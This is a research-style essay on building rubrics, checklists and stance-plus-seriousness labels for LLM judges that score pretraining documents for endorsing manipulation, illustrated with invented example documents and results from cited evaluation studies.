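One remedy is to replace the single question with several narrower ones. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call these atomic criteria in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of how researchers write rubrics for language models. Raters answer yes or no to whether a text has a property, instead of rating how much of it the text has. The survey presents this change as a way to remove ambiguity about degree. In one project it covers, researchers broke rating scales into yes/no criteria, used only those relevant to each case, and found that raters agreed significantly more. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, uses 48,562 such criteria, written by doctors.

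In *OpenBioRQ*, a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions (Jeong, 2026), the Spearman correlation between judge models was 0.35 when they scored answers freely on a few abstract qualities. Jeong then had a strong model write five to eight specific criteria for each question and froze them before grading. With these checklists, the correlation rose to 0.82.

This is weaker support for yes/no questions than it seems. The judges could answer "met", "partial" or "not met", worth 1, 0.5 and 0, so the checks weren't strictly yes/no. The new criteria were also far more specific than the old qualities, and Jeong credits the improvement to all judges having the same fixed criteria. Both figures compare language models with each other, and models that share a checklist can also share its mistakes. Jeong left agreement with human experts for later work. Jeong's judges also had a new checklist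 for each question, while a corpus scorer would have to use one checklist for millions of unrelated documents.

A direct test of checklists gave mixed results. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of writing checklists with eight judge models, for 48 combinations. Each judge evaluated the same material ten times, and a checklist was used only where its verdicts were inconsistent. When judges picked the better of two responses, this selective use improved results significantly in 20 of the 48 combinations. When they rated single responses from 1 to 5, it did not improve results significantly in any combination. No single way of writing checklists was best throughout.

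Rating single responses is closer to labelling documents, so this result counts against checklists for manipulation. But the test was hard to pass, because it used only 250 responses and the human ratings that served as the standard were inconsistent, with correlations between raters of about 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. The ratings also concerned how well a response followed instructions, which is hard to judge without considering the whole response. Chen and colleagues report that judges who consider the whole text do better when completeness matters, because a list of separate checks makes it harder to notice what is missing. Judging endorsement depends less on the whole text, since one passage can establish it, although the judge still has to notice if the author later takes the advice back.

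The survey also warns that a bad checklist can be worse than none. In one experiment, GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics a model had written without much care.

*DECOR* adds some evidence that splitting a judgement helps. It breaks a scenario into single facts and has a model rate how the response treats each one, using a four-point scale for each of four kinds of manipulation, such as omitting or distorting the fact. The response's overall score is a weighted average of these ratings. A randomly chosen deceptive response outscored a randomly chosen honest one 93.5% of the time, compared with 89.9% when the same model judged directly whether a response was deceptive. The ratings are graded, so the benefit seems to come from asking about one thing at a time and not from the yes/no format.

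### A checklist for endorsing manipulation

Here is a five-question checklist for manipulation, with answers for D and for E, the management guide that recommends isolating staff until they resign. The first question uses a distinction from *DECOR*'s rubric, which does not penalise a text for quoting, criticising or warning about false content.

| Question | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the text recommend or approve of a way of influencing people, and not merely describe, quote, criticise or warn about it? | Yes | Yes |
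| 2. Does this way of influencing people work by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness? | Yes | Yes, arguably |
| 3. Does the text explain how to do it? | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Are the targets in distress, or dependent on whoever does it to them? | No | Yes |
| 5. If it works, will the target probably lose something hard to replace, such as a job or life savings? | No | Yes |
| Number of yes answers | 3 | 5 |

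The totals match the intuition that E is worse than D, but they can also rank the textbook chapter in B above D. B gets a no on question 1 because it warns against manipulation, but if it explains how swindlers take old people's savings, it gets a yes on the other four and totals 4, compared with 3 for D. Chen and colleagues describe the general problem that a sum treats criteria as independent even when one is a precondition for the rest. The solution here is to count the answers only if questions 1 and 2 both get a yes, and otherwise to score the document 0. B then scores 0 and D still scores 3.

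This rule makes E's score depend heavily on its most doubtful answer. A judge who thinks that isolating someone exploits their need for colleagues gives E a 5, and a judge who disagrees gives it a 0. With a plain sum, the second judge would still have given it a 4. But the checklist shows that the judges differ on question 2, so the developer can add a sentence there saying that a need for company counts as a weakness, and ask only that question again. If the judges had each given E a single overall score, say a 4 and a 1, the developer would have to work out from their explanations whether they disagreed about the definition, the tone or the harm.

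Requiring two yes answers also reduces false alarms. Suppose that 1% of documents endorse manipulation and that a judge gets any single question wrong 5% of the time. If the judge asks one broad question, 16% of the documents it flags will be real endorsements. If it has to answer yes to both question 1 and question 2 before flagging a document, the figure rises to 78%, assuming that its mistakes are independent and that the right answer to both questions is no for every other document. The second assumption is too optimistic for the documents that matter most. The right answer to question 2 is yes for B, so a single mistake on question 1 would flag it, and a single mistake on question 2 would flag an honest negotiation column. But the judge would have to make two mistakes to flag a recipe or a bus timetable, and a corpus contains many documents like these.

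### Counting yes answers produces a grade

The checklist consists entirely of yes/no questions, and its result is a number from 0 to 5. A developer can use this number like any other grade, for instance by removing documents with a total of 4 or more, which would remove E and keep D. Existing methods already work this way. Furuhashi and colleagues describe one called CheckEval, which scores a text by the share of its questions that get a yes. Jeong weights each criterion from 1 to 3, computes

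score = Σ*wv* / Σ*w*

where *w* is the weight and *v* the verdict, and counts an answer as a success if the score reaches 0.5. The small judgements become a grade, and the grade becomes a yes or no.

The conversion also works in the other direction, because any level on a 0-to-5 scale equals the number of yes answers to five questions, from "Is it at least a 1?" to "Is it at least a 5?" FineWeb-Edu's judge came close to doing this openly, since its prompt assigned one point to each of five criteria. Supporters of grades and flags therefore disagree less about the form of the label than about which questions to ask and when to combine the answers.

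A checklist total still carries less information than a level on a graded scale. The questions on a graded scale are nested, because a document that is at least a 4 is also at least a 3, so the level determines all five answers. Five checklist answers can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, but a plain sum has only six possible values, and ten of the combinations add up to 3. A total of 3 could belong to D or to a text that endorses a much crueller practice without explaining how to do it. Texts can also tie at the top of the range. If F's scripts cost the bereaved their savings, F gets five yes answers, the same as E. Chen and colleagues report a similar weakness in rubrics for good answers, which separate poor from acceptable better than good from excellent.

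Storing the five answers separately avoids part of this loss. A developer can later change the weights, drop a question that judges answer inconsistently, or remove every document with a yes on questions 1, 2 and 5, none of which is possible with the total alone. The corpus classifier then has to predict five labels, but it can do so in one pass over the document. It still needs enough positive examples of the rarer answers, as it would for the levels of a graded scale.

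## The case for labelling stance separately from seriousness

A single grade for endorsing manipulation combines whether a text recommends a practice with how much the practice would hurt its target. The textbook chapter in B may describe far crueller methods than the invented bid in D, but B warns readers against them, while D recommends its own. If a judge gives both documents a 2, the grade doesn't show this difference, and a yes/no flag doesn't show the difference between D and the sales manual in F. The alternative is to record stance (whether a text criticises, reports, depicts or endorses the practice) and seriousness as separate labels.

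Researchers in neighbouring fields already label stance separately from other judgements. *No Note Is an Island* (2026), on crowdsourced fact-checking, labels a reader comment's stance and toxicity separately, because someone can support a correction and still be abusive. Annotators for *Directed Social Regard* (2026) used one slider to rate how far a text opposes or advocates a person or topic, and another to rate people from harmful to helpful.

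### Three labels for five harms

The closest example for pretraining data is Mendu and colleagues' scheme, which labels each page Safe, Topical or Toxic for each of five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as health disinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. Under illegal activities, for instance, an ethical hacking tutorial is Topical and a detailed guide to financial fraud is Toxic.

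To test their judge, they first ran a deliberately over-inclusive prompt on a million random pages, which left about 50,000 candidates. They drew most of their 491 test pages from these, spread across topics, and added some unrelated pages. Two in-house experts labelled every page independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. The formula is

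α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The judge (GPT-4 Omni with their prompt) reached an F1 of 0.83 on the Toxic label. HarmFormer has one output for each harm, and each output chooses among the three labels. Its F1 was 0.85, but the accuracy of both varied a lot between harms:

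| Harm | Toxic pages in the experts' set | Judge's F1 against the experts | HarmFormer's F1 against the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The last column counts the judge's mistakes as correct answers. The judge sometimes mistakes reports of a harm for promotion of it, so HarmFormer partly learned its main kind of false alarm from the judge. HarmFormer also missed 56% of the pages that the judge had labelled Toxic for hate and violence. Some of the judge's figures rest on very few pages. For example, the judge's recall of 0.83 on self-inflicted harm comes from finding 10 of 12 pages.

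The prompt also worked much worse with judge models other than GPT-4 Omni. GPT-4 Omni found 79% of the Toxic pages, Gemini 2 Flash 55%, Gemma 2 27B 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek's R1 only 3%. Mendu and colleagues expected a drop because they had tuned the prompt on GPT-4 Omni. Newer models may well do better, but a developer who switches judges should check the new one against human labels before relying on it.

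### What a topic-level flag would remove

Without the Topical label, a flag for "this page is about a harm" would catch discussion along with promotion. The judge's prevalence figures give a rough idea of the damage:

| Corpus | Toxic | Topical | Flagged by topic | Topical share of flagged pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 7.5% | 45% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 8.9% | 76% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 14.5% | 73% |

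The sums are upper limits, since a page could be Topical for one harm and Toxic for another. The imbalance is far worse for hate and violence, where 3.5% of FineWeb pages discuss them and 0.3% promote them, so a topic-level flag would remove about twelve pages of discussion for each page of promotion. Manipulation could easily show a similar imbalance, because news reports, psychology articles and consumer advice all discuss it.

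People seem to want to keep much of what existing filters remove. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited two word lists and two classifiers on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample favoured sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so this figure isn't an error rate for a whole corpus. The students also differed fairly often about what to remove, with a kappa of 0.46. Stance was only one of their reasons for keeping a sentence. They marked 76 sentences as practical information and 54 as political viewpoints.

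### How far this carries over to manipulation

None of the five harms covers manipulation. F might count as a guide to fraud, but D and E would probably be labelled Safe for every harm. The judge does label some manipulative advice Toxic, such as a passage that tells the reader to text a man a photo of a fake positive pregnancy test and copy in his girlfriend. Guides to buying drugs on the dark web get the same label, so the label shows that a text promotes something harmful but not how harmful it is. Mendu and colleagues describe their labels as capturing both intent and severity, but the labels mostly capture intent.

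The design should carry over easily, because manipulation could be added as a sixth harm with its own three-way output. Accuracy is harder to predict, but the results for hate and ideological harm are probably a better guide than those for sexual content, where vocabulary is enough to identify most pages.

A judge can also get stance wrong when labelling stance is its only task. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on replies that quote hate speech or misinformation in order to rebut it. GPT-4 mistook the quotation for the replier's own view in 20% of replies to hate speech and 23% of replies to misinformation. When asked whether the replies themselves were hateful or misinformation, it wrongly answered yes in only 9% and 10% of cases. A separate stance question therefore doesn't automatically reduce false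 alarms.

The two kinds of mistake tended to occur together, though. GPT-4 condemned 15.8% of the replies whose stance it had misjudged and 4.5% of the others. Part of that gap may arise because some replies are hard to interpret in every respect. But prompts that explained the distinction significantly reduced the errors, which suggests that a rubric should explain it too. GPT-4 is an old model, and current judges may have different error rates.

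### Discussion is not half of promotion

Coding Safe, Topical and Toxic as 0, 1 and 2 produces a graded scale of how much a page has to do with harm, not how much it endorses it. For example, a chapter that teaches people to resist manipulation is Topical and scores 1, while a bus timetable is Safe and scores 0. But the chapter might improve a model's conduct more than the timetable would, and in that case it should have the lower score.

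The coding also gives wrong scores when a judge is unsure. If documents like E get Safe half the time and Toxic the other half, regression would give E a 1, which means Topical, although nobody thinks E merely discusses manipulation. HarmFormer avoids this by treating the labels as separate classes.

Mendu and colleagues also gave six language models the openings of 10,376 web passages and had the judge label what the models wrote. The models produced Toxic text from 9.6% of Safe openings, 76.2% of Toxic openings, and 12.3% of a group that appears to combine Safe and Topical openings. If discussion were halfway between Safe and Toxic, Topical openings would lead to Toxic text about 43% of the time. The combined figure could then be as low as 12.3% only if Topical openings made up about 8% of the group, which is unlikely in a benchmark that sampled across all three labels. So discussion seems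 much closer to Safe than to Toxic, at least as a prompt. Training on discussion could have a different effect.

Some researchers put stance on a single scale. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) proposes a continuous scale that runs from positive speech about identity groups, through counterspeech and then neutral speech, to calls for genocide. This puts counterspeech and hate on opposite sides of neutral speech. A similar scale for manipulation would put B first, then the bus timetable, then D, E and F. The paper's scale therefore supports an order from criticism to endorsement, but not one from Safe through Topical to Toxic. In C, the con man wins and the author neither approves nor objects, so it has no obvious place on either scale.

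Rasch models, the statistical method behind that scale, offer a way to test whether labels behave as an order. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies one to language models that rate hate speech. Leaving out the terms for the question and the rater, the model is

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − τₖ

where θ is a text's position on the scale, *P*ₖ the probability that it gets response *k*, and τₖ the threshold between responses *k* − 1 and *k*. With labels coded 0, 1 and 2, the middle one is the most likely response only when θ lies between τ₁ and τ₂. If τ₁ turns out to be higher than τ₂, no text has 1 as its most likely label, and raters jump from 0 to 2 as θ rises. Mendu and colleagues report no such test of their labels. A developer could run one on a sample, but a good result would show only that the labels follow some order, which might be relevance to the topic and not endorsement.

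### The two-field label

With two fields, the judge first chooses a stance and then grades seriousness, but only for texts that endorse the practice. The invented documents might come out like this, with the middle column showing the three-way label if manipulation were a sixth harm:

| Document | Three-way label | Stance | Seriousness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, news report | Topical | Reports | – |
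| B, textbook chapter | Topical | Criticises | – |
| C, novel scene | Topical, probably | Depicts | – |
| D, negotiation column | Toxic | Endorses | 1 |
| E, management guide | Toxic | Endorses | 4 |
| F, sales manual | Toxic | Endorses | 5 |

Asking in steps is practical at scale. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, had a language model write short ethical reflections on 51.4 million pretraining documents. They prompted the model to look for themes such as exploitation and deception, and then decide whether the text endorses harm or merely depicts or reports it. They kept no separate stance label, so the project doesn't show how accurate those decisions were. The prompt also included the rule "Marketing language is commercial speech, not deception". That rule makes sense for product pages, but a judge that followed it might excuse F's scripts.

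Labelling in steps may also keep reassuring language from outweighing bad advice. *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat that suggests infecting a disliked person and later turns to safety advice. When asked directly, the language model Qwen3.5 classified the chat as harmless. When it worked through the topic, evidence, severity and type of harm, it took the earlier suggestion into account. This is only one example, but business advice often has a similar mix, pairing a ruthless tip with a line about respecting people.

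A small classifier can learn both fields in one pass. Its training loss is

loss = *L*ₛₜₐₙcₑ + *y* · *L*ₛₑᵣᵢₒᵤₛₙₑₛₛ

where *y* is 1 if the judge chose "endorses" and 0 otherwise, so only endorsing texts teach the classifier about seriousness. To rank documents, a developer can multiply the probability of endorsement by the expected seriousness. If the classifier gives D a 0.95 chance of endorsement and F a 0.70 chance, as in the earlier example, D scores 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and F scores 0.70 × 5 = 3.5. F now ranks higher, as it should. But the product mixes confidence with seriousness again. A 30% chance of a 5 and a 75% chance of a 2 both come to 1.5, so the developer should store the two numbers and not just their product.

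Long documents need a rule for combining labels, because one chapter may condemn a trick that another recommends. *ConspEmoLLM* (2024) describes such a rule in the COCO dataset of tweets about Covid conspiracy theories. Each tweet is labelled Unrelated, Related or Conspiracy for each of twelve theories, and its overall label is Conspiracy if any of those twelve labels is. Similarly, endorsement in one passage could decide the label for a whole document, unless the author later takes the advice back. This kind of rule only requires deciding which label takes priority, so Related doesn't have to count as halfway to Conspiracy.

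### What the second field costs

The second field adds little computing, since a judge can give both labels in one reply. Most of the extra work is in checking, because human raters have to agree on both labels. Errors in the two labels also accumulate. Suppose a judge recognises 79% of endorsements, like the judge of Mendu and colleagues, and puts 82% of those at the right level, which is about the accuracy Yu and colleagues report for severity in chats. Only 65% of endorsing documents would then receive two correct labels. The figures come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration.

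Another drawback is that some combinations of stance and seriousness are rare. Grading seriousness only for endorsements gives eight possible labels for texts about manipulation: three other stances and five levels of endorsement. Grading it for every stance gives twenty, and many of them would be nearly empty. Even the smaller design requires searching for positive examples. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) began with 500 tweets for each theory and had to label more positive ones because the classes were so unbalanced. It counted a tweet as endorsement only if the tweet explicitly affirmed the theory. That rule is easy to apply, but a strict reading would not count E as endorsement, because the guide never affirms manipulation under that name.

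Seriousness may also be worth grading whatever the stance, because a text can condemn a practice and still contain everything needed to carry it out. When Minder and colleagues graded chatbot replies for harm, a working phishing email scored about 80 out of 100, even in a reply about spotting such emails, while an abstract description scored about 5. B could also score high if it printed a complete swindler's script. This matters most to a developer who wants a model not to know the methods. For a developer worried that a model will come to approve of manipulation, B's disapproval probably matters more than its script.

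A developer who will act only on endorsements could get nearly the same information from one scale on which every other stance scores 0. Separate stance labels are worth the extra work if the developer also has plans for A, B and C, such as keeping B in the corpus or using all three as negative examples when training the classifier to detect endorsement.

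## What each level should say

A grade for seriousness is useful only if judges can tell a 3 from a 4, whether or not the grade is paired with a stance label. That depends largely on the anchors, the written descriptions of each level. Anchors for pornography or racial abuse are fairly easy to write, because a judge can point to specific words. Anchors for manipulation are harder to write, because some of the worst advice is politely worded.

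### The SafeLM safety scale

The nearest published example is the 0-to-5 rubric that Maini and colleagues wrote for SafeLM, the language model they trained on filtered and rewritten text. Each level covers several kinds of content, condensed here:

| Level | Language | Subject matter | Advice and encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Respectful, no profanity | No adult themes, violence or references to illegal activities | – |
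| 1 | Mild swearing or slang | Passing references to alcohol, mild romance or stressful topics | – |
| 2 | Minor insults, sarcasm | Brief, indirect mentions of politics, religion or controversy | Mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer |
| 3 | Stereotypes and insults to social groups, without aggression | Sexual themes, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime | – |
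| 4 | Slurs, strong profanity | Extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to illegal activities | Detailed advice that could lead to harm, encouragement of self-harm or violence |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats | Graphic adult content involving illegal activities, private information disclosed without consent | Promotion of illegal or harmful actions, or instruction in them |

Each level also has a note on audience, from suitable for everyone including children at 0 to unsuitable for any public platform at 5.

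The anchors for 0 and 1 are mostly about whether a child should read the text. Level 2 covers both a sarcastic remark and a pension tip that lacks a disclaimer. Level 3 covers a sexist stereotype and a brief mention of a burglary. Level 4 covers slurs, conspiracy theories and detailed accounts of crime, and level 5 covers lessons in harming people and the publication of someone's address. The rubric combines several scales, and a text can be at 0 on one and 5 on another. Chen and colleagues say the criteria in a good rubric divide into independent units. These levels don't, so a score of 4 by itself could mean foul language or a detailed crime report.

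For crime, the score rises with the amount of detail. A brief mention earns 3 and a detailed reference earns 4, whatever the writer thinks of the crime. Approval matters only near the top of the scale, where the rubric is unclear. Its one worked example, a sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government, gets a 4 because it advocates an illegal act, but the anchor for 5 includes promoting illegal actions. Perhaps a vague political outburst deserves a lower score than an instruction manual, but no anchor makes that distinction.

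A literal reading of the rubric would give the six invented documents roughly these scores:

| Document | Score | Anchor that applies |
|---|---|---|
| A, news report on pressure selling | 3 or 4 | Brief or detailed reference to an offence |
| B, textbook chapter on manipulation | 4 | Detailed references to fraud |
| C, novel scene with a con man | 3 or 4 | Brief or detailed reference to a crime |
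| D, column that advises inventing a rival bid | 2, or 5 | Mild financial advice, or promotion of a harmful action |
| E, guide to isolating staff until they resign | 0, or 5 | None, or instruction in a harmful action |
| F, sales manual for exploiting the bereaved | 5 | Instruction in a harmful action |

E contains no swearing, sex, violence or crime, and management advice isn't financial, legal or medical, so none of the levels between 0 and 5 fits. A judge who takes "performance culture" at face value has no reason to score it above 0, but one who recognises that the guide teaches managers to drive people out of their jobs can score it 5. A developer who removed everything at 3 or higher would lose A, B and C, which don't recommend manipulation, and might keep D and E, which do.

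Maini and colleagues designed their rubric to judge whether text suits the general public and schools, and crime news may well deserve a score above 0 on that question. But a developer can't turn the rubric into a scale of endorsement by adding the word "manipulation" to each level.

### Adding points or taking the highest level

The SafeLM rubric uses the word "points" for its levels, but the judge is supposed to assign the highest level that applies, not add points up. FineWeb-Edu's judge adds one point for each criterion a page meets. Penedo and colleagues found that adding points worked best for educational value, where a page with several modest strengths is probably better than a page with one.

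Manipulative advice doesn't accumulate in this way. Consider a blog post with five tips for salespeople:

- claim that stock is running low
- pretend to ask a manager for a discount
- mention another buyer who doesn't exist
- tell every customer that they have excellent taste
- raise a price in the morning to cut it in the afternoon

A second text might be a one-page script for phoning new widows, claiming that their husbands had ordered something before they died, and asking for payment. If each tactic earns one point, the blog post gets 5 and the script gets 1. If the judge gives one point for a mild tactic and five for a cruel one, the two texts tie. Both results are wrong, because the harm the script does to widows doesn't depend on how many white lies the blog post contains.

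Sums also grow with length. A 300-page book on negotiation with one mild trick every 50 pages would score six points and reach the top of the scale, although a reader might remember it as fairly honest.

Adding up points and taking the highest level met give the same result when the criteria are nested, meaning that a text can't meet the fourth without meeting the first three. Criteria for endorsement aren't easy to nest. F, for example, is consistently cruel and recommends no mild tactics, so a judge who added points literally would withhold the point for "recommends a mild tactic" and give F a lower score.

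Taking the highest level has its own weakness, which is that a single passage decides the score. Suppose a judge wrongly gives a high score to 1% of harmless passages. If its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless book of *n* passages gets a high score is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 26% for 30 passages. The rule also ignores repetition, so a column that recommends one white lie gets the same score as a book that recommends a hundred. A developer who cares about repetition could record the number of such passages separately, which would keep a pile of small tricks from looking like one large cruelty.

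### An illustrative scale for endorsement

The following anchors are an untested example of a scale for endorsement of manipulation. The judge assigns the highest level that applies.

| Level | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | No endorsement. The text doesn't concern manipulation, or it reports, analyses or criticises it |
| 1 | Shows manipulation as normal, without comment |
| 2 | Approves of manipulation in passing, without advising anyone to do it |
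| 3 | Recommends a mild tactic, whose target would lose little or could easily recover |
| 4 | Recommends a seriously harmful tactic, with steps for carrying it out |
| 5 | Gives sustained instruction in exploiting vulnerable people |

The six documents would score as follows:

| Document | Score | Reason | What a judge might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | It reports manipulation and the fine that followed | Little, unless the subject alone raises the score |
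| B | 0 | It explains tactics in order to warn readers | A reader could use the tactics it explains |
| C | 1 | The con man wins and nobody comments | A story about a con doesn't present cons as normal, so 0 |
| D | 3 | It tells readers to lie, and the other party probably overpays | Bluffing is an accepted part of bargaining, so 0 |
| E | 4 | It explains how to isolate people until they lose their jobs | Staff depend on their managers, so 5. Or isolation is open pressure and not manipulation, so 0 |
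| F | 5 | It supplies script after script for use on grieving people | Little, though a single short script might only earn 4 |

C and E are the most contestable. C is hard to score because its anchor sets two conditions, "shows as normal" and "without comment", and the scene clearly meets only the second. Many crime novels would raise the same question. There is some reason to have a level 1, since a company history that treats lying to customers as part of a busy day might influence a model more than a report on a court case would. But nobody knows whether it does, and a developer who thinks depiction is harmless could merge level 1 into level 0.

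The possible scores for E range from 0 to 5 for two unrelated reasons. One is the old dispute over whether manipulation has to be hidden, which the developer can settle with a sentence in the rubric. The other is that "vulnerable" can be defined narrowly or broadly. E stays at 4 if the word covers only people in distress or people whose age or illness makes them easy to deceive, but it moves to 5, along with most manipulative management advice, if the word covers anyone who depends on the person applying the pressure.

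The scale also has no level for a text that recommends a seriously harmful tactic without giving any steps. The simplest fix is to extend level 3 to such texts, though "ruin her reputation if she won't sell" would then score the same as an invented bid. Removing the requirement for steps from level 4 would keep those two examples on different levels, but a one-line remark would then score as high as a manual.

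A deeper problem with level 2 is that a memoir whose author fondly recalls emptying a widow's savings gets a 2 because it gives no advice, while D gets a 3 for recommending a bluff. The lower levels measure how strongly a text endorses manipulation, but the upper levels mostly measure how much harm the manipulation would do. The scale is narrower than the SafeLM rubric, but it still combines stance and seriousness, and only separate labels for the two would completely avoid this awkward order.

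The numbers also only have meaning within their own scale. D gets a 3 here because the first three levels are reserved for texts that give no advice, but it would get a 1 on a scale that graded only seriousness. A developer therefore can't move a cutoff from one rubric to another, even if both run from 0 to 5.

Judges will probably tell the ends of this scale apart more reliably than the middle levels. A warning about fraud differs from a manual for committing it in several visible ways, whereas levels 1 and 2 may differ by a single adjective. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes a similar difficulty.

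One team that used rubrics to grade chatbot answers wrote a description for every score. For some criteria, even experts couldn't reliably apply the fine differences between five levels, so the team used yes/no rubrics instead. A developer could check for the same problem by having several people score a few hundred documents and counting how often they confuse neighbouring levels. If they can't tell 1 from 2, those levels should be merged.

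### The matching yes/no definition

A yes/no rubric for the same property could read:

> The label is **yes** if the text approves of or recommends influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, even if it does so politely or in passing. The label is **no** if the text only reports, depicts, analyses or criticises such influence, or if it recommends honest persuasion.

Under this definition, D, E and F get a yes and A, B and C get a no. A cutoff of 2 on the illustrative scale gives the same labels, and any other cutoff gives different ones. A cutoff of 1 adds C to the texts counted as harmful. A cutoff of 3 leaves out the memoir about the widow's savings, and a cutoff of 4 leaves out D as well.

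A developer can write a yes/no definition for any of these cutoffs. Replacing "approves of or recommends" with "recommends" would roughly match a cutoff of 3, and adding "in a way that could make them lose a job, a home or their savings" would come close to a cutoff of 4. But each change requires labelling the sample again.

The yes/no definition avoids the gap between levels 3 and 4, and nobody has to decide whether a few scripts amount to "sustained instruction". It does not resolve the dispute over whether E counts as manipulation.

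Graders should agree more when they have fewer options, and *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, reports a large gain. Agreement between people and judge models, measured by an F1 averaged over the possible answers, was about 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could answer yes, partly or no, and about 0.72 to 0.76 when they could answer only yes or no. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity. But some of the gain comes from having fewer options to guess from. If all answers are equally common, random guessing scores 0.33 with three options and 0.50 with two. The result is still a reason to be careful about adding middle levels, which are hard to define.

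### Do better descriptions and examples help?

The most detailed test of examples comes from essay marking. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score school essays on 13 criteria, such as organisation and word choice. They then added background information and three marked essays (one good, one average, one poor) to the rubric. They measured agreement with human markers by Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of essays:

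τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

This is the form without ties, and Huynh and colleagues used a version that allows for them.

GPT-4o's agreement with the human markers rose on all 13 criteria, by 0.01 to 0.11. On word choice in one set of essays, it rose from 0.45 to 0.55. Ignoring ties, this means the share of pairs that GPT-4o and the markers put in the same order rose from about 73% to about 78%. Llama's agreement rose significantly on two criteria and fell significantly on three. In a second task, judging whether a response had followed instructions, the additions made no significant difference to either model.

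Huynh and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed because the marked essays answered the same question as the essay under review, while the sample responses in the second task came with different questions. For corpus scoring, this suggests that an example sales script may not help a judge much in scoring a management guide, so the examples should come from several kinds of writing.

Huynh and colleagues also found that cutting a long list of examples to three reduced GPT-4o's agreement with human markers on two sets of essays and increased it on a third. The long lists explained each score for the first two sets but not for the third. They think the explanations may have mattered more than the scores. This is a guess from three cases, but adding a sentence of explanation to each example takes little work. They couldn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the background information,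 and both models are now old.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also supports combining descriptions with examples. It concludes that judges need both a description of each score and a reference answer to match human ratings well. A web page has no reference answer, so scored examples are the nearest substitute.

Clearer wording can also make judges agree more with each other without making them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which five judge models applied rubrics. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote only the clauses on which they disagreed most, adding examples to some. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.58 to about 0.65, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved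 enough to count as an effect. As a control, rewriting randomly chosen clauses did little for agreement among the judges, but on the summaries they agreed with the experts at least as well as they did after the targeted rewrite.

If five judges split over E, a new clause saying that workplace policies count as ordinary management would make them all agree on 0, which is the wrong score. A developer who improves anchors therefore needs scores from people who already agree on the property. In Huynh and colleagues' instruction-following task, a judge's overall scores matched human scores significantly better on responses where all three human raters agreed.

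A longer rubric may also make a judge more consistent without making it more discerning. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that detailed instructions made scores more consistent when the prompt changed, but hardly improved judges' ability to tell better responses from worse ones.

Yes/no labels also depend on how the question is worded. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models classify 600 answers as accurate or not. Detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, although design choices rarely affected overall accuracy. A change in wording can therefore lead judges to make about as many mistakes as before, but in the opposite direction. In a corpus where endorsement is rare, a shift towards false alarms would remove a lot of harmless text.

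All this evidence comes from scoring essays, summaries and chatbot answers, mostly for quality. It supports trying examples and checking them against human scores, but it doesn't show that any wording would make judges agree about endorsement.

### Features a judge can point to

Judges tend to apply their own standards to words like "harmful", "mild" and "serious". An anchor is easier to apply if it names something in the text. "Recommends" could mean that the text contains an instruction to the reader, a script to copy or a statement that the tactic is worth using. "Seriously harmful" could mean that the tactic is likely to result in the loss of a job, a home, savings or contact with family. "Vulnerable" could mean that the text singles out people who are grieving, ill, in debt or dependent on whoever applies the pressure, but the developer would have to accept moving E to 5.

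The case for describing levels by observable features is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that people and judge models agreed most on sentence similarity and toxicity, and attributes this to objective cues in those tasks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared judge models with human raters on seven sets of graded texts. On six of them, every general-purpose judge gave lower scores than the raters on average, possibly because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing this on learners' essays by supplying a sample essay for each level and replacing labels such as "native-like" with features a judge can see. They haven't run that test, and they call their explanation exploratory.

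Observable features can also mislead. A judge looking for instructions will find many in B if the chapter describes a scam in the imperative, as textbooks often do. The anchor should therefore name both the feature and what the writer does with it, for example "tells the reader to use the tactic, not just how swindlers use it".

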